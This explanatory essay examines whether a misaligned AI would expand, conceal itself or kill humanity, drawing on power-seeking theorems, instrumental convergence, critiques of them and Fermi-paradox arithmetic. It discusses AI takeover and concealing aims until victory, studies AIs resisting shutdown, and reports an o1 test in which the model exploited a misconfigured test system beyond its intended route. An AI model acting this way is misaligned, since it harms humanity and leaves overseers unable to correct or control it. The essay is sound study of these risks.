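# Whether misaligned advanced AI would expand, conceal itself or eliminate humanity

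## Three outcomes and the terms needed to discuss them

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Researchers disagree about what such a system would do if it became powerful enough to overcome human opposition. It might spread across the Earth and later through space to gather matter and energy, hide from people or from other civilisations, or kill everyone. The question also matters to astronomers, because a machine that spreads through a galaxy should leave traces that others could see, and so far nobody has found any.

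Expansion, concealment and the elimination of humanity are separate claims, and someone can accept one and reject the others. People often treat them as a single prediction, in which the AI hides until it is strong, kills everyone and then expands into space, but this is only one possibility. Expansion means the spread of an agent's machines and of its control over matter and energy, on Earth or beyond it. Concealment means that the agent deliberately hides its existence, its abilities or its aims. Elimination means killing everyone. Each outcome may or may not occur, which gives eight combinations, and the table lists five of them.

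| Expands? | Conceals itself? | Kills everyone? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An AI hides its aims until it can win, kills humanity, then spreads into space |
| Yes | No | Yes | An AI builds industry openly, and so fast that the Earth becomes too hot for people |
| Yes | No | No | An AI spreads through the solar system and beyond but leaves the Earth habitable |
| No | Yes | No | An AI copies itself to a few rented servers, stays small, and nobody notices |
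| No | No | Yes | An AI kills everyone because people threaten it, then stays where it is |

The answers can change over time, because an AI that hides during its first year may have no reason to hide in its tenth. Concealment also depends on the observer. An AI could deceive people about its aims without trying to hide from distant astronomers, or the reverse. Only deliberate hiding counts as concealment. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper on why the sky looks empty, describes machine industry that grows through space in a form that is hard to observe from afar. If nobody designed that industry to escape notice, it counts here as expansion without concealment.

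### Takeover, extinction and disempowerment

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power by any means other than making deals with people and honouring those deals. This definition follows *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. If people handed control to AIs in exchange for something and the AIs kept their side of the bargain, the result might be regrettable, but it would not be a takeover.

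Extinction means that every human dies. In its estimates, Redwood Research counts only cases where the takeover causes the deaths and everyone is dead within 300 years. It counts people as alive if they agreed to have their brains scanned and run as software, and as dead if an AI rewired them without consent to have wildly different preferences. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicidal" for events that kill all or almost all humans. An event that left ten thousand people alive in shelters would be omnicidal in this sense but would not be extinction, so an estimate of one probability can't be used for the other.

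Disempowerment means that people survive but no longer have a say in what happens to the world. A takeover that spares people still disempowers them, and Redwood Research expects that it would probably make the long-run future much worse even if it killed few people. Extinction does not strictly require a takeover, since an AI could in principle kill everyone and then break down, for example because nobody was left to run the power stations.

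A lack of interest in expansion does not make an AI safe either. Redwood Research allows that some AIs might not care about building industry quickly, or might dislike change for its own sake. People could still die as a side effect of whatever those AIs did instead.

### Goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) describes it as the agent's *raison d'être*, to which the agent tailors everything else it does. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but people do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with most other things they want. An AI might similarly kill people as a means to another goal,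 without any ill will towards them.

Bostrom also proposes the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. The name comes from graphs with axes at right angles, where a point's position along one axis does not determine its position along the other. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A very intelligent system could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, or making as many paperclips as possible. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated motives, and a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

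If this thesis is true, we cannot assume that a system clever enough to overpower humanity would also be wise enough not to want to. We then have to ask what an AI with a quite alien goal would do.

One objection from moral philosophy is that there may be objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully understands them may feel moved to act on them. If so, a sufficiently intelligent AI would become good by learning. Bostrom replies that a system could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp such facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He could be an excellent planner even if this preference is irrational.

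The reply seems sound, though much of its force comes from the narrow definition of intelligence. The example of the Tuesday man does not refute somebody who thinks that superhuman planning *cannot* come without moral insight, but that person still needs an argument for the connection. The thesis is also weaker than people sometimes think. It concerns which minds are possible, not how likely engineers' actual methods are to produce a mind with a dangerous goal. Predicting how such a mind would behave requires a further premise, instrumental convergence, which is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as survival and resources.

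### The Fermi paradox

The astronomical side of the debate goes back to a lunch at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, probably in the summer of 1950. The physicist Enrico Fermi was eating with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York when he suddenly asked where everybody was. The others laughed, because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Jones's *Where Is Everybody?*, a later report from the same laboratory, collects the three companions' recollections, which differ on what followed. York remembered Fermi estimating the chances of Earth-like planets, of life and of technology, and concluding that visitors ought to have come long ago and many times over. Teller did not believe that much came of the conversation. York only hazily remembered Fermi's own explanations, all of which left open the possibility that extraterrestrials exist: interstellar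 flight might be impossible, it might never be worth the effort, or technological civilisations might not last long enough.

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) began from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He argued that if there were other civilisations in the galaxy, some would have achieved space travel and settled the galaxy, as people have settled the Earth. Since none are here, he concluded that they very probably do not exist. The Fermi paradox is the more general tension between the many places where civilisations could have arisen and the absence of any sign of them.

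Hart's argument depends on how long it takes to cross a galaxy. He supposed ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light, which on his figures would need to start out with about nine times their own weight in nuclear fuel. A civilisation would send expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, the colonies there would do the same, and so on, so the frontier would expand as a sphere. Without pauses, it would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waited about as long as a voyage takes before launching the next one, the crossing would take about 1.3 million years. The galaxy is around ten billion years old, more than 7,000 times as long as the slower crossing.

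Hart therefore thought it unlikely that other civilisations exist but have not had time to reach us. Even if the journey takes a generous two million years, the galaxy's history is about 5,000 times as long. For this explanation to hold, the first spacefaring species must have appeared less than two million years before us, which is possible but would be a remarkable coincidence.

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler rebuilt the argument around machines. He started from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea of a machine that copies itself. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. The biologist Ornstein observed in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982) that replacing Hart's colonists with machines avoids the fragility of living travellers and the cost of keeping them alive. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes*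 (2026) quotes Tipler's point that a civilisation need build only a few probes, enough for one to copy itself in another solar system, after which the rest cost it nothing. He allowed 300 million years to fill the galaxy, which is far longer than Hart's estimate but only 3% of the galaxy's age. Tipler also assumed that the probe would have roughly human-level intelligence, which would make it an AI in present terms.

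*Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence* calls the argument powerful and the replies to it weak, while *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) calls it a sophism. One real gap in the argument is that extraterrestrial technology could be here without having been seen. Nobody would overlook a settled Earth or a dismantled Jupiter, but a small installation among the asteroids could go unnoticed, as even Hanson (1998) concedes in *The Great Filter*. The argument therefore counts much more strongly against thorough, conspicuous expansion than against a few quiet probes.

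The economist Robin Hanson calls the missing explanation the Great Filter, meaning whatever step or steps make it very unlikely that dead matter leads to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. He lists nine steps: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the stage humanity has reached now, and an explosion of colonisation. Since nothing we can see seems to have completed all nine, at least one step must be much harder than it looks. If the hard step is in the past, such as the origin of cells, humanity has been lucky and may face no major obstacle ahead. If it lies between the present and the last step, something stops civilisations like ours, and AI takeover is one candidate. Hanson therefore concludes that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news,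 because the easier it was for life to get this far, the more of the filter remains ahead.

### The universality test

A filter that lies ahead has to stop nearly every civilisation. Hart made this point against explanations based on alien psychology or politics. If the inhabitants of Vega preferred spiritual contemplation to travel, that might explain why they stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants a thousand years later also stayed, or why the civilisations of Procyon and Altair did. An explanation that works for 50% of civilisations, or even 90%, leaves the rest free to come. Hart wrote that one or two civilisations may well have destroyed themselves in nuclear wars, but that it is implausible that every one of 10,000 did.

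The arithmetic is short. Let there be N civilisations, and let each expand with probability q, independently of the others. Each fails to expand with probability 1 − q, so the chance that none expands is

(1 − q)^N.

With q = 1%, the chance of silence is about 90% for ten civilisations, 37% for a hundred, and 0.004%, or one in 23,000, for a thousand. For a thousand civilisations to leave a 50% chance of silence, q would have to be below roughly 1 in 1,400. The universality test is to check whether a proposed explanation of the silence would have to hold for every civilisation. If it would, an explanation that covers only most civilisations is not enough.

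In this formula q covers a civilisation's whole history, so Hart's point about the Vegans' descendants applies. A civilisation with a 1-in-10,000 chance of turning to expansion in any given millennium has a chance of nearly 10% over a million years. N may also include civilisations outside our own galaxy. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) assumes that probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. He calculates that half the universe would be full by now if such probes arose at a rate above roughly one per million galaxies.

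The same reasoning applies if several AIs share power on Earth. Redwood Research notes that only some of them would need to want a rapid industrial expansion for it to happen, unless the others coordinated to prevent it or fought them.

Kipping calls explanations that require every civilisation to choose alike the "monocultural fallacy", a term from the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues. Calling them a fallacy is a little hasty, because the formula assumes that civilisations are independent and that we know q. The first assumption fails if civilisations share a cause. If physics rules out interstellar travel, it does so for everyone, and an empty sky is no more surprising with a thousand civilisations than with one. Doubt about q matters just as much. Suppose we think it equally likely that some barrier stops every civilisation, so that q is zero, or that no such barrier exists and q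 is 2%. The average is still 1%, but with a thousand civilisations the chance of an empty sky is about 50%, where the simple formula gave 0.004%.

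## Why an AI with almost any goal might seek more resources

Matter and energy might help an AI with almost any goal, as money helps people with most of the things they want. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, is a robot that plays chess. It would try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess without power. It would also break into other computers to copy itself. Even though nobody had given it an interest in resources, it would try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with chess and nearly everything else.

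Bostrom put the idea into the form that most later writers discuss. He argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist.

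### The premises

The argument that an AI would spread without limit depends on three premises: the AI has goals about the state of the world, more resources help with most such goals, and its goals set no stopping point.

The first premise is easy to overlook, and it may not hold. The chess robot presumably has a register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can raise the number directly and ignore the chessboard. Omohundro compares this to the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres and refused food. The AI might also have no goals at all in the relevant sense. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks why a system could not direct air traffic or manage someone's finances without wanting anything, as existing technology does.

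Omohundro thinks that advanced AIs will end up with clear goals because inconsistent ones are wasteful. Suppose you would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. You could drive in circles forever and never end up better off by your own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids all such traps only if it behaves as though it had a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and chose the actions with the highest average number, weighted by probability. An AI that can rewrite itself would have a reason to become such an agent. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that does not expect anyone to offer it bets that exploit its inconsistency loses little by being inconsistent, and it saves effort.

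But even a perfectly consistent AI could have a utility function about anything, such as the number in a register, never telling a lie, or finishing today's work. The first premise is therefore a guess about what training produces, and we can't derive it from rationality alone.

The second premise is more secure. Bostrom points out that mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including computers, backup systems, defences and living beings. Resources are therefore useful even for quite abstract goals. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the planet and everyone on it into computers to help. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, observes that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it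 means making the goal more likely to be achieved, then extra resources promote only goals whose achievement is still uncertain.

Bostrom argues that an AI could have reason to keep acquiring resources even if it had nobody to impress and already had enough computers to run its own mind. Much human accumulation is about status, which would not motivate such an AI, but further resources would nearly always have some use. They would also become easier to acquire, since, as Tipler had noted, self-replicating probes require almost no effort from their builder after the first few. Even a slight benefit would then be enough reason to acquire more.

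This reply depends on comparing benefits with drawbacks, and most of the objections concern that comparison. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow, for example, says that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't going to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take.

### Power on a small graph

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to replace these informal arguments with a proof. It models the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function, which represents the goal, gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 1 is very patient.

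The paper's main example is a fork with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a state the agent can never leave. The left exit leads to a room with two spots, L1 and L2. The agent can stay at L1 for as long as it likes, but if it visits L2, it has to go back to L1 on the next step. The right exit leads to a similar room with spots R1 and R2, where the agent can stay at either. Once the agent takes any exit, it cannot return to the fork.

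Power here means the ability to achieve a range of goals. Formally, the power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent is already there and can't do anything about it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

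Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent gets the same reward forever, so the power of shutdown is the average reward, 1/2. From R1 the agent can pick the better of two spots, so the power of R1 is the average of the larger of two random numbers, 2/3. The power of L1 is in between, at 7/12 for a very patient agent, because when L2 is the better spot, the agent can be there only every other step.

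Turner and colleagues then prove that going right is optimal for "most" reward functions, in a particular sense. If a reward function makes left better than right, swapping the rewards of the two rooms makes right better than left. Every case that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so among all the ways of shuffling the same rewards over the states, cases that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right. The reverse does not hold, because the right-hand room offers an extra option, which is to stay at the second spot.

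By the same reasoning, most random goals favour avoiding shutdown. With the random rewards just described, a very patient agent should go right in about 47% of cases, left in about 29% and into shutdown in about 24%. The share favouring shutdown falls as the number of alternatives grows. If there were a thousand other places to settle, each as likely as shutdown to be the best, shutdown would be the best choice about one time in a thousand. In Pac-Man, where death is a single final state and a living player can reach thousands of different loops, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual score.

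Turner and colleagues prove this only for optimal policies in finite worlds, whereas real systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. They *conjecture* that patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power tends to disempower anyone else. The result is also not a tautology. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a state with power 3/4 and a state with power 2/3, and the more powerful state is the right choice for only a third of random reward functions. Its extra options raise the average, but reaching them is a detour for most goals.

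In a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli drop the original paper's weakest assumption, that the decision-maker acts optimally. The tendency to seek power holds for many ways of making decisions, provided that changing the decision-maker's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. But the argument still relies on counting goals, which is the critics' main objection.

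### What counting goals can show

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that disempowers humanity to gain resources must either give human disempowerment too little weight or value something else so highly that the gain outweighs it.

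He then makes three objections to the theorem. One is that resistance to shutdown is the wrong thing to prove. Resisting shutdown would help an AI take over if it already wanted to, but it does not explain why the AI would want to. Power in the technical sense is only the ability to achieve one's own goals, and an agent could seek it to save the whales.

For his next objection, he replaces the shutdown state in the graph with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. In each state the AI does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than either room, and the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, we can make AIs safe by giving them a Dreamland. But if we think a clever AI would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and treat them as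 it treats shutdown, then the number of states doesn't explain the AI's choice in the original graph either.

Dreamland is a strong objection to counting states, but a weaker one to the older argument about resources, which doesn't depend on counting them. An AI that makes paperclips would seek iron because it can make paperclips from it, however many kinds of dream are available.

The remaining objection is that the goals an agent could have had tell us little about the goal it has. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two options would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. But his upbringing did not assign his values at random, so it isn't luck that he is not a criminal. He expects that a superintelligent AI with imperfect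 but decent training would likewise learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence that AIs understand such things, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

He is right that the theorem contains no model of training. But the test with GPT-4o is weak evidence, since a system can give the correct moral answer without being motivated by it, and what it says about a hypothetical plan may not match what it does. His argument is also mainly a reason to doubt that AIs will be badly misaligned, so it has less force here, where we assume that an AI has goals its developers would not endorse.

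Fewer conditions must also hold for an AI to expand than for it to cause a catastrophe. Reluctance to harm people affects how an AI expands more than whether it does. For example, an AI with this reluctance might leave the Earth alone and still take the asteroids.

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. He represents them by giving each way the world could go a number for how much the AI likes it. Each number has the same expected value, is as likely to fall above that value as below it, and is independent of the others. In a one-off decision between two acts with different expected consequences, the AI is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing the power grid and the other is doing nothing. With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

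He does find that an AI with random desires leans towards acts with predictable results. An act that might lead to many different worlds has a value close to the average, while an act that leads to one world for certain can be much better or much worse, so it is more likely to be the best option. The AI also leans towards keeping its desires and towards acts that leave it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources, and concludes that random desires support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

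However, comparing single acts hides a bias towards later choices, which can be very large. Suppose that an AI can carry out any of ten plans right away, or build a factory first and then carry out any of a thousand others. It is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. But if all 1,010 are equally predictable, the best one starts with the factory about 99% of the time. Gathering resources often opens up more plans, as building the factory does. But it also tends to make the future harder to predict, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. In a reply to commenters on a draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case they raised.

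Drawing desires at random has a deeper problem. If the value of each world is independent of the rest, a world with a million paperclips and a world with a million and one are no more likely to be close in value than any other two, though someone who wanted paperclips would value them almost equally. A random draw would almost never produce a goal such as "as many paperclips as possible", or any other goal that a person could recognise. Turner and colleagues face a similar difficulty, and they acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others because designers try to specify good ones. Neither theorem shows which goals training will produce. Whether an AI would seek more resources depends on whether more matter and energy would serve those goals, and on whether the goals have limits.

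### Goals with limits

Limiting an AI's goal to one region of space does little to limit the resources it could use. Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use resources from the rest of the cosmos to build computers that work out how best to arrange the planet, and defences to protect it.

A time limit is more effective, because later resources cannot change earlier events. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Any time it spent developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would delay the delivery. An AI that cares only about what happens before Friday might still take whatever helps it by then, including other people's property, but it has no reason to launch a probe that arrives in forty years. After Friday it has no preferences left, and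 what it does then depends on details of its design.

Discounting the future is a softer limit of the same kind, but Bostrom argues that it need not stop expansion. The speed of light means that the resources within reach grow only as some power of time, while the discount shrinks their value exponentially. But the discount also applies to the resources spent on expansion. Seen from today, a probe launched in a hundred million years brings almost no benefit, but the resources used to launch it are also worth almost nothing. When the time comes, the AI faces the same choice that it faces now.

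An AI that discounts the future would launch an interstellar probe only if the eventual return made up for the delay. Reaching the nearest star at a tenth of the speed of light takes about forty years. With a discount of 10% a year, a probe on a forty-year voyage has to return 68 times the resources spent on it. A machine that can copy itself and exploit a whole planetary system might easily do that. If the AI halved the value of the future every year, the probe would have to return about a trillion times the resources spent, which is harder but perhaps still possible. If it halved the value every day, no voyage between stars could be worthwhile. So discounting prevents expansion into space only if it is severe, and an AI that impatient could still want quick gains on Earth.

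The most promising limit is on quantity. Suppose two AIs each have a factory that can make a million paperclips. One wants as many paperclips as possible, while the other wants at least 32 and has no use for more. Either could try to seize more resources and raise its output a thousandfold, with a 1% chance that people notice, defeat it and melt down everything it has made.

The first AI expects to make a million paperclips if it stays put and 990 million if it expands. It would expand even if the chance of defeat were 99%, since a 1% chance of a billion paperclips still gives an expected ten million.

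The second AI makes its 32 paperclips and checks them. Suppose a one-in-a-million chance remains that it has miscounted or that one of them is faulty. More resources could at most remove that chance of error, but trying to get them carries a risk ten thousand times as large, so the AI should stay where it is.

Bostrom argues that even this AI might acquire resources without limit, provided that expansion has no relevant downside. It could use them to keep rechecking the paperclips, since each check would bring some benefit, though less than the one before. If the AI has become so strong that its chance of defeat is only one in ten million, the extra checks are worth it.

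| Goal | Chance of defeat if it expands | Result of staying put | Result of expanding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 1% | 1 million paperclips | 990 million paperclips on average | Expand |
| At least 32 paperclips | 1% | 99.9999% chance of success | At most 99% | Stay |
| At least 32 paperclips | 1 in 10 million | 99.9999% chance of success | Up to 99.99999% | Expand |

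If extra resources would remove a chance ε of failure, but trying to get them has a chance r of ruining everything, the second AI expands only when r is smaller than ε. The two AIs behave very differently while people can still fight back, but may behave alike once nobody can stop them. The second AI would also become dangerous sooner if people were the main threat to its paperclips, because ε would then be large.

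One could instead build an AI that accepts any plan with, say, a 99% chance of success and looks no further. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that such an AI would limit itself. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he points out that it could also reach 99% by building a second AI that goes to extremes. Similarly, a very lazy person who could build tireless servants might find that building them takes the least effort. This shows that the design permits disaster, but how likely disaster is depends on how the AI picks among acceptable plans. An AI that picks the easiest or most familiar plan would seldom build a superintelligent servant to make 32 paperclips.

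He also argues that training is likely to produce a messy goal with perhaps a hundred parts, and that one part without a limit is enough to make the AI seek more resources. If 99 parts are easy to satisfy and the last always benefits from a little more energy, the AI will satisfy the 99 and use all its remaining resources on the last. That follows if the AI adds the parts together and none counts against expansion. He expects an unlimited part because goals without limits are simpler to specify, so training would tend to find them. This is plausible, but he offers it as a sketch of a technical argument and gives no measurements.

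A long expansion also requires that the AI's goal stay the same, or at least that any goals that replace it favour expansion too. Bostrom counts protecting one's goals among the things most agents would pursue. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a recent paper by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that rationality requires this, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. An obvious reply is that an agent that foresees the change can act to prevent it, and has a reason to, while it still has the goal. The paper does not dispute the argument about resources, and an AI whose goals drifted might keep expanding for different reasons over time.

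### Selection by developers and by competition

The arguments so far are about what a single AI would do. Another argument is about which AIs would end up in control of most resources, given that many might be content with little.

Developers are likely to replace an AI that seeks few resources. MIRI observes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped there, Meta or some other company would carry on. The most profitable AIs solve hard problems, which requires persistence. In one security test of OpenAI's model o1, the program it was meant to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and got the answer from that copy. Yudkowsky compares this persistence to the way the chess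 program Stockfish contests every pawn without having any feelings about pawns. A version that occasionally let its opponent have a pawn would be harder to write.

Unlike the theorems, this gives a reason why actual developers would move towards ambitious systems. But a system can persist at a task without seeking unlimited resources. The model in the security test, for example, found an unexpected route to a finite goal. Customers also want AIs that stop when the job is done, and a company would discard an AI that seized its neighbours' servers, just as it would discard the one in the woods, if it noticed in time. Commercial selection therefore favours capable and persistent systems, but it favours unlimited acquisition only where nobody can detect or punish it.

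As in the universality test, a single exception could expand even if most AIs are content. But AIs are unlikely to be independent of each other, because companies copy each other's methods and run many copies of the same model. This could make the AIs all content or all expansionist.

A single AI that keeps expanding can end up with most of the resources, even if all the others are content with what they have. Suppose a hundred AIs begin with equal shares, and one doubles its holdings every year while the others stay as they are. After seven years it owns more than half of everything, and after ten years 91%. By then, we can't infer what is happening to most of the resources from what the typical AI does. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson applied this kind of reasoning to space colonists. If nobody can travel faster than light, the colonists at the frontier will be the descendants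 of those who were best at getting there first, whatever the civilisation that sent them had wanted.

The growth argument holds only if there is unclaimed material to take, growing does not leave the expander worse off, and the other AIs let it happen. Ninety-nine contented AIs could unite against the hundredth in its first year, when they would outweigh it 99 to 1, but by the eighth year they would be the weaker side. Bostrom notes that an AI that arrives late may find that its competitors have already secured everything within reach. This kind of selection does not apply to a single AI with no rivals, at least until distant copies of it begin to differ from one another.

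Competition may also force an AI that wants only to protect a small territory to expand, because it cannot trust its neighbours to stay small. It could avoid this if the AIs were able to verify each other's intentions and enforce an agreement. Bostrom suggests that one way to do this might be for an AI to adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let the others inspect it.

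## How far an AI could expand and what a delay would cost it

Whether an AI has reason to hurry depends on how much of the universe it could reach and how quickly that shrinks while it waits. Nobody has built a self-replicating probe, so the estimates combine known physics with much less certain guesses about future engineering.

### Crossing the galaxy slowly

Sergey Ivliev, in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10 kg probe that travels at 1% of the speed of light, or 3,000 km a second. Its kinetic energy is

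½mv² = ½ × 10 kg × (3 × 10⁶ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules,

which is 12.5 gigawatt-hours. A one-gigawatt power station could supply that in about half a day, or in a full day if the launch wasted half of it. The disc of the galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so the probe would cross it in about ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. At the 10% of light speed that Hart assumed, each probe would need a hundred times as much energy.

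To fill the galaxy, the probes also have to multiply. Ivliev supposes that each successful probe produces two or three more from local materials, which gives between a million and a billion within a few million years. He calls full self-replication a "strong and dangerous requirement" and thinks local repair, scavenging and a supply of spare parts would be enough. This makes the engineering easier, but if a probe cannot make its own computer chips, for example, its descendants will stop spreading when the chips run out, unless somebody sends more. If each probe launches three others, more than one in three must also arrive and work, or the line will probably die out.

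### From Mercury to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask whether a civilisation could send probes from a single star to every reachable galaxy. They assume that engineers will eventually reproduce anything that occurs in nature, including self-copying and intelligence, and that machines can do any task that people can.

In the plan, machines first build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to throw material into orbit around the Sun, where it becomes more solar collectors. These beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, half the material is suitable for collectors, and turning it into working collectors takes five years. On these figures, one square kilometre of panels lifts enough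 material in five years to make about 670 square kilometres more. About six such rounds would surround the Sun. In the full calculation, Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four.

An acorn weighs about a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns, so the paper allows 30 grams for a probe that can land on an asteroid and build whatever it needs, including an AI to run it. Its upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a very cautious design published in 1980.

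Magnetic guns then launch the probes, so they don't have to carry fuel to speed up. They still need fuel to stop, and the amount grows exponentially with speed. To brake from half the speed of light with a nuclear fission engine, a 30-gram machine needs a rocket of about 31 tonnes, a million times its own weight. Braking from Ivliev's 1% of light speed with the same engine would add less than a third to the machine's weight.

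| Speed | Braking engine | Mass of each probe | Greatest distance (light years) | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title is how long the Sun would take to supply the energy to launch the fusion probes. Sending two to each galaxy requires about 1.5 billion probes, and launching each one takes 9 × 10²⁰ joules, for a total of 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, and a sixth of that reaches the probes after losses in the collectors and the guns.

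Each probe would fly directly to its galaxy and then send copies of itself to all the stars there, so two or three generations would reach nearly everything. Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated that civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. Hart's question about the Milky Way therefore applies to those galaxies too.

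### Doubts about the engineering

The plan dismantles Mercury implausibly fast, given the heat this would produce. Lifting the whole planet against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and the plan uses roughly ten times that in total. If even a tenth of that total ended up as heat in the planet, the surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate it away in a few years. But the AI doesn't need the whole planet, because with a thousandth of the collectors it could make the same launches in about 250 days.

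The size of the replicator matters more. With 500-tonne replicators instead of 30-gram ones, collecting the energy for the fusion launches takes 11,400 years rather than six hours. That is still very short compared with a galaxy's history, but the estimate assumes that such a machine can be built.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rockets and dust to be their weakest. They assume that a fission engine could reach 90% of its theoretical efficiency. Halving that efficiency would multiply the mass of the 31-tonne rocket by about 300. A probe might avoid the problem by braking against the magnetic field of its destination galaxy, but they leave this option out to be cautious.

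At 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = e^(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A is the area that the probe presents to the dust, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. For the most distant galaxies R is about 31, which they round up to 40. If there were ten times as many large grains, R would rise to roughly 700 trillion. They warn that it would then be difficult to get beyond our Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity holds together with our own. By their formula this seems too gloomy, because a galaxy a billion light years away would still need only about 13 probes.

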